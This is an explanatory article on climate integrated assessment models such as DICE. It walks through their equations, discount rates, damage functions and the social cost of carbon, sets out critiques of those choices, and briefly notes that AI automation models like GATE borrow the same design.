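# Climate Integrated Assessment Models, Their Critics and the Lessons for AI Models

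## What integrated assessment models are and why they matter for AI modeling

An integrated assessment model (IAM) combines knowledge from two or more fields in one set of equations. Climate IAMs combine economics with the physical science of climate, and economists use them to estimate how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide does and how fast the world should cut its emissions. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus of Yale University first published in 1992 and last revised, with Lint Barrage of ETH Zurich, in 2023. Governments have based rules on such estimates, but critics object that the estimates depend on choices the modelers could easily have made differently. The dispute now matters outside climate policy because researchers have begun to build models of artificial intelligence (AI) with the same design.

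### How the parts connect

The economy and the climate affect each other. People burn coal, oil and gas to produce goods and services, which releases carbon dioxide that stays in the air for centuries and traps heat. Warming harms crops, coasts and health, so the economy produces less than it otherwise would. Governments may respond by taxing carbon or limiting emissions, which has an immediate economic cost and lowers emissions from then on.

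An IAM has equations for each of these steps. *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), a guide for lay readers from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, divides Nordhaus's model into three modules. One tracks carbon as it moves between the air, the surface ocean together with living things, and the deep ocean, and calculates the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air over time. Another converts that concentration into a global temperature. The economic module calculates output, the damage from warming and the next round of emissions. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) instead combines the two physical steps into a single climate block and gives damage its own block.

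Climate scientists can project warming without modeling the economy, but they need emissions projections as an input. Nordhaus (2011), in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, pointed out that the big climate models of the 2000s used emissions scenarios that other researchers had written years earlier. Those models didn't calculate how the resulting warming would affect the economy that produced the emissions. An IAM includes this feedback, but its physics is much cruder.

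To compare a cost today with a harm in 2100, the modeler needs a common unit. Nordhaus's example is an economy that produces only corn. Its people can eat the corn now or store some for when a hotter climate spoils harvests, and the right amount to store depends on what corn is worth to them now and later. In the full model, "corn" stands for everything people value, including leisure, health and a decent environment. Cutting emissions then looks like any other investment, in which society gives up some consumption today to have more later.

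DICE calculates the best plan for a hypothetical social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses how much the whole world saves and how far it cuts emissions in each period. The best plan is the one that maximizes human welfare over the coming centuries. The same equations can be used to project what happens under other policies. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, compared several using the 2016 version. In the baseline, which assumes current policies continue, the average carbon price was roughly $2 a ton. The planner's optimal price for 2020 was $35, and holding warming below 2.5 °C required a price of $229.

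### Weighing damage or meeting a target

Modelers use the name IAM for two rather different tools. A cost-benefit IAM compares the cost of abatement (cutting emissions below what they would otherwise be) with the damage it prevents. It combines a simplified model of the economy, in which a few equations represent whole industries, with a small climate model. Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks of climate change*, name three as especially influential: DICE, PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) and FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution).

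A process-based IAM describes energy and land use in detail, including power plants, fuels, vehicles, crops and forests. Its users typically start from a given target, such as 2 °C of warming, and look for a cheap way to meet it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, notes in its *Annex III* on modeling methods that, with few exceptions, process-based IAMs do not represent how warming damages the economy. Such models are still widely used to study emissions pathways, according to *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026), a paper on imitating them with machine learning. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, dates the first examples of both kinds of IAM to about thirty years earlier.

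The two kinds overlap somewhat, since Nordhaus can impose a temperature ceiling on DICE, as he did for the $229 figure. In practice, they differ in whether they include climate damage in the calculation. They also tend to differ in size. The 2016 version of DICE has about 240 lines of working code, and a run of a thousand years takes five seconds. IGEM, a large model that American policy analysts use, has some 4,000 variables for every year and 40,000 lines of code, and its main developer considers it too complicated for outsiders to modify. An economist can use a small model to compare costs and benefits in full and test the comparison against thousands of different assumptions, but can say little about particular industries or regions.

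Most of the criticism in the chapters that follow concerns cost-benefit models. To balance damage against cost, a modeler must first put a dollar value on damage, and the IPCC calls the difficulty of doing so perhaps the most important limitation of IAMs. Modelers who take the target as given can leave that valuation to others. But many models of both kinds assume perfect foresight, meaning that investors know all future prices and technologies, which real investors do not.

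### Four terms

The *damage function* is the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a percentage loss of economic output. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus's April 2023 working paper on the latest DICE model, multiplies the square of the warming in degrees Celsius by 0.3467 percent. Three degrees of warming costs 3.12 percent of output, or about $3.1 trillion a year in an economy that produces $100 trillion. Because the warming is squared, six degrees costs four times as much, 12.5 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the equation for large temperature increases because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C.

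Most of that loss lies far in the future, and economists give future losses less weight. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which they reduce that weight. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 of harm a century from now counts as $7.60 today, while at 2.5 percent it counts as about $85, eleven times as much. That difference involves no climate science. When Nordhaus ran the 2016 model with a very low discount rate, the best carbon price for 2020 rose from $35 to nearly the price that the 2.5 °C ceiling required.

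The *social cost of carbon* combines damage and discounting. It is the present value, in dollars, of the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. One way to estimate it is to run a model twice, the second time with an extra ton of emissions in some year, and add up the discounted difference in harm. If the extra ton did $2 of harm every year for a hundred years, its social cost would be about $63 at a discount rate of 3 percent and $40 at 5 percent. In DICE the harm grows as the world warms and the economy expands, so more of it falls late and the discount rate matters more. Nordhaus's estimates for a ton emitted in 2020 range from $22 at 5 percent to $133 at 2.5 percent. Under the planner's best policy, the carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon, so that each emitter pays for the harm. Where no such tax exists, regulators can compare the social cost of carbon with the cost of a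 rule, as American agencies have done for cars and buildings.

All these numbers depend on inputs that nobody knows exactly. In a *Monte Carlo run* the modeler solves the model many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from chosen distributions, and examines the spread of results. The average of these results can differ from the result at the middle input values. Suppose warming is equally likely to be 2 °C or 4 °C. By the 2023 damage function, the loss is 1.4 percent of output in the first case and 5.5 percent in the second. The average is about 3.5 percent, compared with 3.1 percent at 3 °C, because the loss rises more between 3 °C and 4 °C than between 2 °C and 3 °C. In a study with the 2016 model, Nordhaus varied five inputs, including productivity growth and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air). The average social cost of carbon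 was about 15 percent above the best-guess figure. Such a run does not measure structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the equations, such as whether damage really rises with the square of the temperature.

### From the first DICE paper to the Nobel prize

Climate IAMs grew out of the energy models of the 1970s. A group chaired that decade by the economist Tjalling Koopmans compared several of these models for a large American study of nuclear and alternative energy. The study named climate change as a key long-term issue, but Nordhaus recalls in his 2011 survey that none of the models included carbon dioxide. At the time, he was adding carbon dioxide to his own energy model, which took economic output as an input rather than calculating it. In 1977 Alan Manne placed an energy system inside a full model of economic growth, and Nordhaus later extended this approach to the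 climate.

The result was DICE. *The 'DICE' Model* (Nordhaus, 1992) starts from the premise that societies should adopt an environmental policy only if its benefits exceed its costs, and should tighten it until the benefits of a little more control would no longer cover the costs. Nordhaus called this strategy "easy to articulate and difficult to execute."

Critics complained that Nordhaus had underestimated harm to things without a market price, and he responded by surveying experts and publishing the results in 1994. Schneider and Lane (2005) report in *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Global Climate Change* that, for an extreme warming of 6 °C by 2090, natural scientists expected economic losses 20 to 30 times as large as conventional economists did. A gap that large is hard to attribute to survey noise. The two professions had different ideas of what a hot world would be like, but the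 model could use only a single estimate of the losses.

Three economists shaped the later argument. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, argued on ethical grounds for discounting future welfare by only about 0.1 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in DICE, which gave him a much higher social cost of carbon (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*). Martin Weitzman of Harvard held that the small chance of catastrophic warming might matter more than everything else in the calculation, and proposed a damage function in which 6 °C of warming destroys half of output. Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 2013 that the models were close to useless for policy, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues believe a decade of better data and methods has weakened his case.

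In 2018 Nordhaus received the Nobel prize in economics "for integrating climate change into long-run macroeconomic analysis." He shared it with Paul Romer, who had shown how economic incentives produce new technology. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2018* (2018), honors a method and says that the laureates "do not deliver conclusive answers." It mistakenly dates Nordhaus's first IAM to the mid-1990s, a few years too late. The Academy's guide for lay readers has a passage headed "Huge uncertainties" and charts four policy paths. One is a run of DICE with Stern's approach to future generations, in which the carbon tax starts six to eight times higher than in Nordhaus's preferred run.

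### The same plan applied to AI

Around the time of the prize, Nordhaus reviewed 25 years of his own projections. A summary of that review by the university research program PCHES, *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, reports relatively small revisions to emissions, carbon dioxide concentrations and temperature, and massive ones to the economic variables, including some for years that had already passed. By the early 1990s scientists understood the physical processes fairly well, but nobody knew as much about how economies would grow. The physical half of these models has had faults too. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite work showing that most economists' climate equations put too long a delay between emissions and warming. Modelers could correct those equations against good climate science, but they have no such standard for the economic harm of a 4 °C world.

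AI modelers are in a similar position, and some have borrowed the form of the climate models. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is subtitled "An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation." It too has three modules and a social planner. Investment buys effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute determines how many of the tasks people are now paid to do can be automated. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Engineers can count chips and dollars, much as chemists can measure carbon dioxide in the air. But there is much less evidence about how computing power translates into automated work, and Epoch's modelers had to choose a curve for that step, as Nordhaus did for his damage function.

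## Building the model: from economic output to the cost of one ton

The damage function is only one of the curves a modeler has to choose. Barrage and Nordhaus's working paper of April 2023 sets out DICE-2023 in 21 equations. They published a revised version in March 2024, with somewhat different results. Most of the equations need only school algebra. Together they lead from the world's economic output to a price for one ton of carbon dioxide.

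### Welfare and output

The social planner maximizes a single number, W:

W = sum over all periods of L(t) × [c(t)^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ)] × (1 + ρ)^(−t)

Here c is consumption per person and L is population. The periods are five years long and begin in 2020, while t in the last factor counts years. The exponent φ, the consumption elasticity, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. Barrage and Nordhaus set it at 1.5, so an extra dollar is worth one eighth as much to someone who is four times as rich. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, gives future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. They set it at 1 percent a year, so the welfare of a person living a century from now counts 37 percent as much as that of a person living today.

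Consumption has to come out of output, Q:

Q(t) = [1 − Λ(t)] × [1 − Ω(t)] × A(t) × K(t)^0.3 × L(t)^0.7

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L now stands for labor as well as population, and A is productivity. Ten percent more capital raises output by 2.9 percent, and ten percent more of both capital and labor raises it by ten percent. Climate enters the economy only through the two brackets. Ω is the share of output lost to warming, given by the damage function, and Λ is the share spent on abatement. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, and this investment adds to the next period's capital.

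Population rises from 7.75 billion toward a limit of 10.8 billion. Productivity grows by about 1.7 percent a year at first and more slowly later. Both paths are inputs, so changes in the climate do not affect them.

### Emissions and the cost of cutting them

Industry starts out emitting 0.291 tons of carbon dioxide for every $1,000 of output, so an economy producing about $136 trillion a year, as the model's does in 2020, emits roughly 40 billion tons. This ratio, the carbon intensity, initially falls by 1.5 percent a year even without climate policy. Land clearing adds 5.9 billion tons a year at the start, and methane and other gases add the equivalent of another 10 billion. The planner then chooses the control rate, μ, which is the share of all these emissions to prevent:

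Emissions(t) = [1 − μ(t)] × [carbon intensity × output + land clearing + other gases]

The model applies the same emissions control rate to coal plants and cattle, though Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that methane from livestock may be harder to cut than this implies.

Abatement costs the following share of output:

Λ(t) = θ(t) × μ(t)^2.6

In 2020 θ is 0.109, so preventing all emissions would cost about 11 percent of output. Preventing half would cost 1.8 percent, because 0.5 raised to the power 2.6 is about 0.165. Because the exponent is greater than 1, each additional percentage point of emissions prevented costs more than the one before.

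The height of the curve depends on the price of the *backstop technology*, a carbon-free technology that could replace all fossil fuels, though at a high price. It might be solar or wind power, safe nuclear power or something not yet invented. Barrage and Nordhaus took its price from the ENGAGE study, a comparison of detailed energy models, which implies that eliminating the last ton would cost $515 in 2050. They assumed that the price falls by 1 percent a year until 2050 and by 0.1 percent a year afterward, so the price in 2020 is about $695.

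Scheidegger (2026), in the graduate lecture script *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, explains how this price sets the level of the whole cost curve. When the planner eliminates all emissions, the last ton must cost the backstop price. With an exponent of 2.6, the average ton then costs the backstop price divided by 2.6, or about $267. In 2020 the emissions under the planner's control are about 0.41 tons per $1,000 of output, so eliminating them costs $109 per $1,000, which is the 11 percent. By 2100 the figure falls to 2.7 percent because the backstop is cheaper and carbon intensity is lower.

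The backstop price is one of the most important numbers in the model. Halving it would halve the cost of every level of abatement, and the planner would cut emissions faster. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that their backstop price is high compared with some estimates for renewable energy or carbon capture.

### From emissions to temperature

Earlier versions of DICE moved carbon between the air and the ocean at fixed rates. Real oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as they take up more carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30 percent of a sudden release of 100 billion tons of carbon remains in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a release of 5,000 billion tons.

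DICE-2023 therefore has a new carbon cycle, DFAIR, which Barrage and Nordhaus adapted from a small climate model called FAIR. It divides the extra carbon in the air among four reservoirs:

Change in reservoir i = (share of emissions entering i) − (carbon in i) / [α × (time constant of i)]

Each reservoir drains at its own speed, and their contents add up to the extra carbon in the air. The factor α slows all four, and it increases with temperature and with the amount of carbon that land and sea have already absorbed. The reservoirs are a mathematical device for imitating the output of larger models. They don't correspond to real places, and their contents can turn negative.

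Scientists measure the heat-trapping effect of carbon dioxide in watts per square meter and call it *radiative forcing*. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount, 3.93 watts. The model adds the effect of other gases directly to the forcing, without including them in the carbon cycle, and this simplification introduces small errors.

Warming has two parts, or "boxes," which respond to the same forcing at different speeds. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the fast box eventually contributes 1.7 °C and the slow box 1.3 °C, giving a climate sensitivity of 3 °C. The fast box completes 71 percent of its warming within five years. The slow box, which reflects the gradual heating of the deep ocean, completes about a third in a century. The working paper swaps the names "surface" and "deep ocean," an error Barrage and Nordhaus corrected in the published version.

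### Finding the best path

A run covers 500 years in five-year steps, and the planner makes two decisions in each, so the computer has to solve for about 200 numbers. It starts from a trial set, calculates the resulting welfare, and approximates the curved equations by straight lines near that set to find a better one. It repeats this until no small change raises welfare. The method can't rule out that a very different path would be better, but Barrage and Nordhaus have never found one. Eleven scenarios take 12 seconds on a 2021 desktop computer.

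At the model's optimum, cutting one more ton costs as much as the damage it prevents. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, a study of aircraft emissions that uses a modified DICE, states this condition for every period. The cost of the last ton is the backstop price times μ^1.6. In 2040 the backstop costs about $570 a ton and the planner prevents 32 percent of emissions (μ = 0.32), so the last ton costs about $92. The working paper reports $90; the difference comes from rounding.

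In the early years, a limit on how fast the control rate can rise overrides this balance. Barrage and Nordhaus do not allow the rate to rise by more than 12 percentage points in five years, so it is 24 percent in 2030 in both the optimal run and the 2 °C run.

The working paper calls the result the "cost-benefit optimal" path, and reports the following for it and three other runs, in 2019 dollars:

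| | Baseline | Paris pledges, extended | Cost-benefit optimal | 2 °C ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rate in 2050 | 7% | 25% | 40% | 58% |
| Carbon price in 2040, per ton | $7 | $47 | $90 | $155 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, billion tons | 90.0 | 55.9 | 24.5 | 1.0 |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.8 °C | 3.25 °C | 2.7 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Damage in 2100, share of output | 5.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
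| Gain in present value over the baseline, trillions | – | $76 | $107 | $83 |

The optimal policy limits warming in 2100 to 2.7 °C, compared with 3.8 °C in the baseline. It gains $107 trillion, only 1.7 percent of the present value of all consumption in the baseline. The 2 °C ceiling gains $24 trillion less, a difference of about 0.4 percent of that consumption. The choice between 2.7 °C and 2 °C therefore barely affects welfare as the model measures it, and a modest change in the damage function or the discount rate could reverse the ranking.

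### The cost of one ton

The social cost of carbon (SCC) comes out of the same calculation. It is the ratio of two effects on welfare:

SCC(t) = − (change in W from one more ton emitted in year t) / (change in W from one more dollar consumed in year t)

The minus sign is there because the first change is a loss and the second is a gain. Dividing the first by the second converts welfare into dollars of year t. Barrage and Nordhaus don't need to run the model again with an extra ton, because the solver calculates both changes while finding the best path.

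For 2020, the working paper gives an SCC of $61 in the baseline and $53 on the optimal path. The baseline figure is higher because damage rises with the square of temperature, so an extra ton does more harm in the hotter baseline world. Under the 2 °C ceiling, the world is cooler but the SCC is $85, because it includes the cost of staying below the ceiling. The ceiling has the same effect as assuming that damage suddenly becomes enormous above 2 °C.

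A simplified hand calculation shows where numbers of this size come from. Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, report that the world warms by about 1.6 °C in climate models for every 1,000 billion tons of carbon emitted. A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so that is roughly 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide. The calculation assumes that the warming arrives at once and never fades, that the world is already 2 °C warmer than before industrialization, and that the world economy produces $200 trillion a year.

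1. One ton warms the world by 0.45 °C divided by 1,000 billion, which is 0.00000000000045 °C.
2. Damage is 0.003467 × T² × output, where T is the warming in degrees. Near T = 2, each further degree adds 2 × 0.003467 × 2 × $200 trillion, or about $2.77 trillion a year.
3. Multiplying the two gives about $1.25 of damage a year from one ton.
4. If that damage grows by 2 percent a year with the economy and the discount rate is 4 percent, its present value is $1.25 / (0.04 − 0.02), or about $62.

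Damage in the first 35 years accounts for half of the $62, and damage more than a century away accounts for about one seventh. A discount rate of 3 percent would double the total.

The result is close to the working paper's $61, but partly by luck, because 2 °C and $200 trillion are figures for a later year than 2020. With the baseline's own figures, the same method gives damage of about 53 cents in 2020 and about $9 in 2100, an increase of 3.6 percent a year. The discount rate in DICE-2023 averages 3.9 percent over the same period, so the discounted damage falls only slightly from year to year, and the second half of the century contributes almost as much to the SCC as the first.

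The published version reports slightly different results. Warming in 2100 is 3.6 °C and the SCC for 2020 is $66 in the baseline, compared with 2.6 °C and $50 on the optimal path. The gain from the optimal policy is $120 trillion. The published version also assumes that the baseline carbon price, which starts at $6, grows by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, so existing policies prevent 22 percent of emissions by 2100 rather than 10 percent.

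Barrage and Nordhaus also changed how they discount. They start with a risk-free return of 2 percent and add half of a 5 percent risk premium, because they take abatement investments to share about half the risk of the whole economy. This gives a rate of 4.5 percent in the near term. A further adjustment for uncertain growth lowers the rate for distant years. At a fixed discount rate of 3 percent, the SCC is $87 in both versions, so the change in discounting probably explains most of the shift in the main estimates.

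### What the modelers fixed in advance

The computer calculates saving and abatement, and the modelers set nearly everything else. Population, productivity, the decline in carbon intensity and the falling price of the backstop technology all follow paths that policy can't change, so in the model a high carbon tax in 2030 doesn't make solar panels cheaper in 2040. Warming reduces output in a given year but doesn't affect productivity growth.

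The planner also has perfect foresight. In DICE, this means knowing future climate damage and abatement costs in advance, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020) points out.

The boldest assumption in the optimal run is that, starting in 2025, every country applies the same carbon price to all controllable emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus call this "optimistic in the extreme" and expect actual policy to be a "dog's breakfast" of taxes, subsidies and exemptions. If all countries cooperate, they can cut emissions wherever doing so is cheapest. If half the world stays out, the rest must make more expensive cuts to reach the same temperature. The 2.7 °C path is therefore a benchmark for comparing policies, not a forecast.

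In the published version of the model, Barrage and Nordhaus treat a 1.5 °C limit as infeasible, even with full cooperation. When they removed the constraint on the speed of abatement as a test, the model could meet the target, but the global carbon price had to reach $400 by 2040 and the present cost was almost $1 quadrillion.

The model's economy produces one good, with no trade between regions and no taxes apart from the carbon price. The model also leaves out the benefit to people's lungs of burning less coal. Barrage and Nordhaus defend this simplicity by arguing that a small model can clearly show the trade-off between consumption today and consumption later, and that questions about trade or tax reform call for other models. This is a fair defense of a teaching tool, but it is weaker when an omitted mechanism would change the trade-off, as two groups of critics have argued.

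### Does early abatement make later abatement cheaper?

In DICE, the cost of preventing 40 percent of emissions in 2050 is the same whether the world prevented 35 percent in 2045 or nothing at all, provided the model's limit on how fast cuts can increase allows the jump. Grubb, Wieners and Yang (2021) call this assumption "temporal independence" in *Modeling myths* and reject it for two main reasons.

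The first is inertia. Coal plants typically run for 40 years and buildings last longer, and past energy transitions suggest that large systems take at least 20 to 40 years to change. If a country keeps building coal plants until 2040, closing them in 2045 will be expensive. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) partly accounts for this in DICE-2023 by tying carbon intensity to capital instead of to current production.

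The second is induced innovation, in which using a technology, or expecting a market for it, makes it cheaper. Grubb and colleagues cite reviews in which a 10 percent rise in energy prices leads to 3 to 6 percent more energy patents. The cost of solar panels has fallen by close to 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity. Between 2010 and about 2020, the average cost of solar power fell by a factor of five, to well below what many institutions in 2011 and 2012 had projected for 2030. Yet the 2016 version of DICE had a higher abatement cost for 2030 than the previous version.

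To see how much this matters, Grubb and colleagues changed the cost equation in DICE-2016. They moved some of the cost from the level of abatement to the speed at which abatement increases:

Abatement cost = a × (control rate)^θ + b × (yearly change in control rate)^θ

The second term is the cost of a transition. Once society has paid it, emissions stay lower at no further cost. This makes early cuts more valuable, because they also make later cuts cheaper. In the standard model, the planner begins by spending 0.055 percent of output on abatement. With the same damage function and discount rate, if the whole cost is transitional and a full transition takes 30 years, initial spending rises more than fivefold, to about 0.3 percent, and warming stays below 2.3 °C.

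The fivefold increase is an upper limit, since it assumes that clean energy eventually costs no more than fossil fuel in every use. Grubb and colleagues think that between half and all of the real cost is transitional, but they present this as a suggestion for further research. The effect of innovation alone is less clear than the solar figures suggest. They note in their review that learning through use can, in theory, either raise or lower the best initial effort, because the planner may gain by waiting for costs to fall. When Nordhaus built a version of DICE in which research reduced carbon intensity, emissions fell more slowly than in the standard model. However, research in that version doesn't depend on how much clean technology people install, and the solar evidence is mostly about installation.

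Barrage and Nordhaus have partly answered the criticism. Their cap on the control rate prevents sudden jumps, which gives the 2023 model a crude form of inertia. But in the optimal run the cap stops mattering soon after 2030, when abatement is rising by only about 8 percentage points a decade while the cap allows 24. The cap also doesn't make early action reduce later costs. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that innovation responds to prices and regulations, calling the evidence "overwhelming," but they leave this response out because economists don't understand it well enough to specify it and because it makes the model harder to solve. As a result, the optimal path in DICE-2023 probably includes too little abatement over the next two decades, although nobody has measured the shortfall.

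### How quickly does warming arrive?

Dietz and colleagues tested the physical half of the economists' models. They first simulated releasing 100 billion tons of carbon at once, about ten years of fossil-fuel emissions, in simplified versions of 256 climate models. The temperature peaked after about ten years and then stayed almost level, because the ocean kept warming and this offset the slow removal of carbon from the air. In the economists' models, the same release produced a peak after 55 years in DICE-2013, 68 in PAGE, 128 in FUND and 180 in DICE-2016.

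A delay between emissions and warming moves damage into the future, where discounting shrinks it. Dietz and colleagues kept the economic half of DICE-2016 and varied only the delay. With a realistic delay of about ten years, the best carbon price for 2020 was $27. A 56-year delay lowered it to $23, and a 112-year delay lowered it to $18. A long delay also exaggerated the discount rate's effect on the price. DICE-2016 did not let carbon sinks weaken as they fill. Adding this effect raised the price from $27 to $30 in 2020 and from $198 to $242 in 2100.

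DICE-2016's optimal carbon price was $37, higher than the $30 that Dietz and colleagues obtained with the best climate equations. Its simulated climate warmed too slowly at first, which lowered the price, and too much in the long run, which raised it by more. DICE-2016 also greatly overstated the cost of meeting a 2 °C target, which required an initial carbon price of $143, compared with $48 under the better equations.

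Dietz and colleagues thought these faults were easy to fix and recommended FAIR for the carbon cycle and a temperature model that responds faster. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) keeps the older box design and fits it to the results of large climate models. Scheidegger teaches with CDICE, a version of DICE-2016 with recalibrated climate equations.

Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the equations, and the change addresses both criticisms. DFAIR includes the weakening of carbon sinks. Half of the fast part of warming now happens in less than three years, compared with 25 years in DICE-2016 and three in the climate models that Dietz and colleagues used as a standard. Barrage and Nordhaus caution that few people have used or reviewed the new carbon cycle. It reproduces past concentrations and the effects of small releases well, but does poorly on a release of 5,000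 billion tons of carbon. This weakness matters most in the hottest runs, since cumulative emissions in the baseline eventually exceed 3,000 billion tons.

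## Choosing a damage function

Improving the climate equations in DICE-2016 lowered its optimal carbon price from $37 to $30. But replacing the damage function in DICE-2023 with another from the economic literature multiplies the social cost of carbon by two and a half. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics," and economists have argued for thirty years about both the estimates and the methods behind them.

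### How Barrage and Nordhaus reached 3.12 percent

Barrage and Nordhaus's April 2023 working paper estimates the damage from 3 °C of warming by adding three parts. The largest, 1.62 percent of output, comes from a synthesis of published studies, most of them from a 2021 review led by Franziska Piontek. These studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Another 1 percent comes from a 2021 study of climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, shifts into a different state. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last 0.5 percent by judgment, to cover harms that nobody can yet measure reliably, uncertainty in general, and recent research that their synthesis missed.

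About a sixth of the total is therefore an educated guess. For a fixed temperature path, damage is proportional to the equation's coefficient, so the guess accounts for roughly $10 of the $61 baseline social cost of carbon.

Because damage rises with the square of the temperature, the single estimate at 3 °C fixes the whole curve, including the 12.5 percent loss at 6 °C, a temperature well outside the range of the underlying studies. The resulting coefficient, 0.3467 percent, is about 50 percent higher than the 0.227 percent Nordhaus used in 2018. Damage in this equation depends only on the current temperature, so a world that warms by 3 °C in fifty years loses the same share of output as one that takes three centuries. Slow sea-level rise counts only indirectly.

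Two other curves show how much these choices matter. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner pooled published damage estimates in 2017 and arrived at much larger losses. Barrage and Nordhaus take 9 percent at 3 °C as a middle value among their preferred results, and run DICE with it as a variant. (The US government later used the same work for one of its damage modules.) Weitzman, in a 2012 paper, kept the loss at 3 °C close to Nordhaus's but added a term with a much higher power:

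Share of output lost = 1 − 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

The last term is negligible at 2 °C and dominates at 6 °C.

| Warming | DICE-2023 working paper | Howard and Sterner, squared form | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 9% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 16% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 36% | 50% |

The Weitzman and DICE-2023 damage functions give almost the same estimate of damages at 3 °C of warming but differ by a factor of four at 6 °C. We therefore can't choose between them using studies of moderate warming, however good those studies are.

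The Howard and Sterner variant raises the social cost of carbon for 2020 from $53 to $132 on the optimal path. Damage at a given temperature nearly triples, but the social cost of carbon rises less because the planner keeps the world cooler. The planner prevents 67 percent of emissions in 2050 instead of 40 percent, and warming in 2100 is 1.9 °C instead of 2.7 °C, so the optimal path stays below 2 °C even without an imposed limit. Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about Howard and Sterner's sample and procedures, but they accept the variant as a reasonable, more pessimistic reading of the literature.

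### A curve without a theory

In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) called the damage functions in most models "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation." Economic theory doesn't indicate what shape the curve should have. The 2008 version of DICE multiplied output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), and Weitzman once suggested exp(−βT²), but neither formula follows from any account of how heat harms an economy. Data don't fix the parameters either, because no country has spent twenty or fifty years at 5 °C above its usual temperature. According to Pindyck, modelers choose parameters that give a loss of 1 or 2 percent at 2 °C and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4 °C, in line with common opinion.

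Some of that common opinion comes from the models themselves. Nordhaus supported his 2008 parameters with an IPCC statement that 4 °C of warming might reduce output by 1 to 5 percent, and the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models. For the 2013 version, Nordhaus added 25 percent to measured damage to cover effects without a market price. He admitted that this was largely a judgment but said it agreed with other studies, including the FUND model. *The environmental economics echo chamber* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, treats this as modelers checking their numbers against one another's.

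Even in DICE-2023, the 1 percent for tipping points comes from another integrated assessment model, which includes a copy of Nordhaus's own equations for the Greenland ice sheet.

Pindyck's point about functional form matters less at moderate temperatures than it seems. If each formula gives a loss of 3.12 percent at 3 °C, then at 6 °C the 2008 formula (with π₁ set to zero) gives 11.4 percent, the exponential one 11.9 percent and the plain square 12.5 percent. Weitzman's 50 percent loss at 6 °C comes from the additional term, which raises temperature to a power of nearly seven, and no observation supports that term or rules it out.

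Barrage and Nordhaus defend their curve by arguing that damage estimates are indispensable for deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions, and that their scenarios stay within the 1 to 4 °C range for about the first hundred years. Their baseline barely does, reaching 3.8 °C in 2100 and 5.4 °C in 2150. Still, damage in the next hundred years makes up most of the social cost of carbon at ordinary discount rates, and Pindyck grants that there is a rough consensus about losses at 2 or 3 °C, though he adds that it may be completely wrong. The objection to the curve is much harder to answer when someone uses it to judge the risk of extreme warming.

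### Counting the sectors exposed to weather

The economist Steve Keen attacked the studies themselves in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2021). Willer (2023) submitted the full article to the Oregon legislature in support of a bill on fossil-fuel divestment.

Keen first criticizes a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus used *enumeration*, which means estimating the harm to each sector and adding up the results. Nordhaus judged that 3 percent of American output came from sectors highly sensitive to climate, such as farming, and 10 percent from moderately sensitive ones. He expected warming to have little effect on the other 87 percent, because it was produced in controlled environments. The loss he could measure for 3 °C of warming came to 0.25 percent of national income. He raised this to about 1 percent to account for everything he had left out, an adjustment he called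 "purely ad hoc," and had a hunch that the true figure would not exceed 2 percent.

The 87 percent that Nordhaus treated as unaffected included manufacturing, mining, transport, finance, trade and government services. Keen objects that Nordhaus confused climate with weather and assumed that anything under a roof was safe. An air-conditioned factory still needs electricity, water, passable roads and workers who can get there. The 2014 IPCC report repeated Nordhaus's assumption for manufacturing and services, but moved mining to the exposed group. Enumeration also omits large categories of harm, and LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, complains that people who use the results rarely give the omission much weight.

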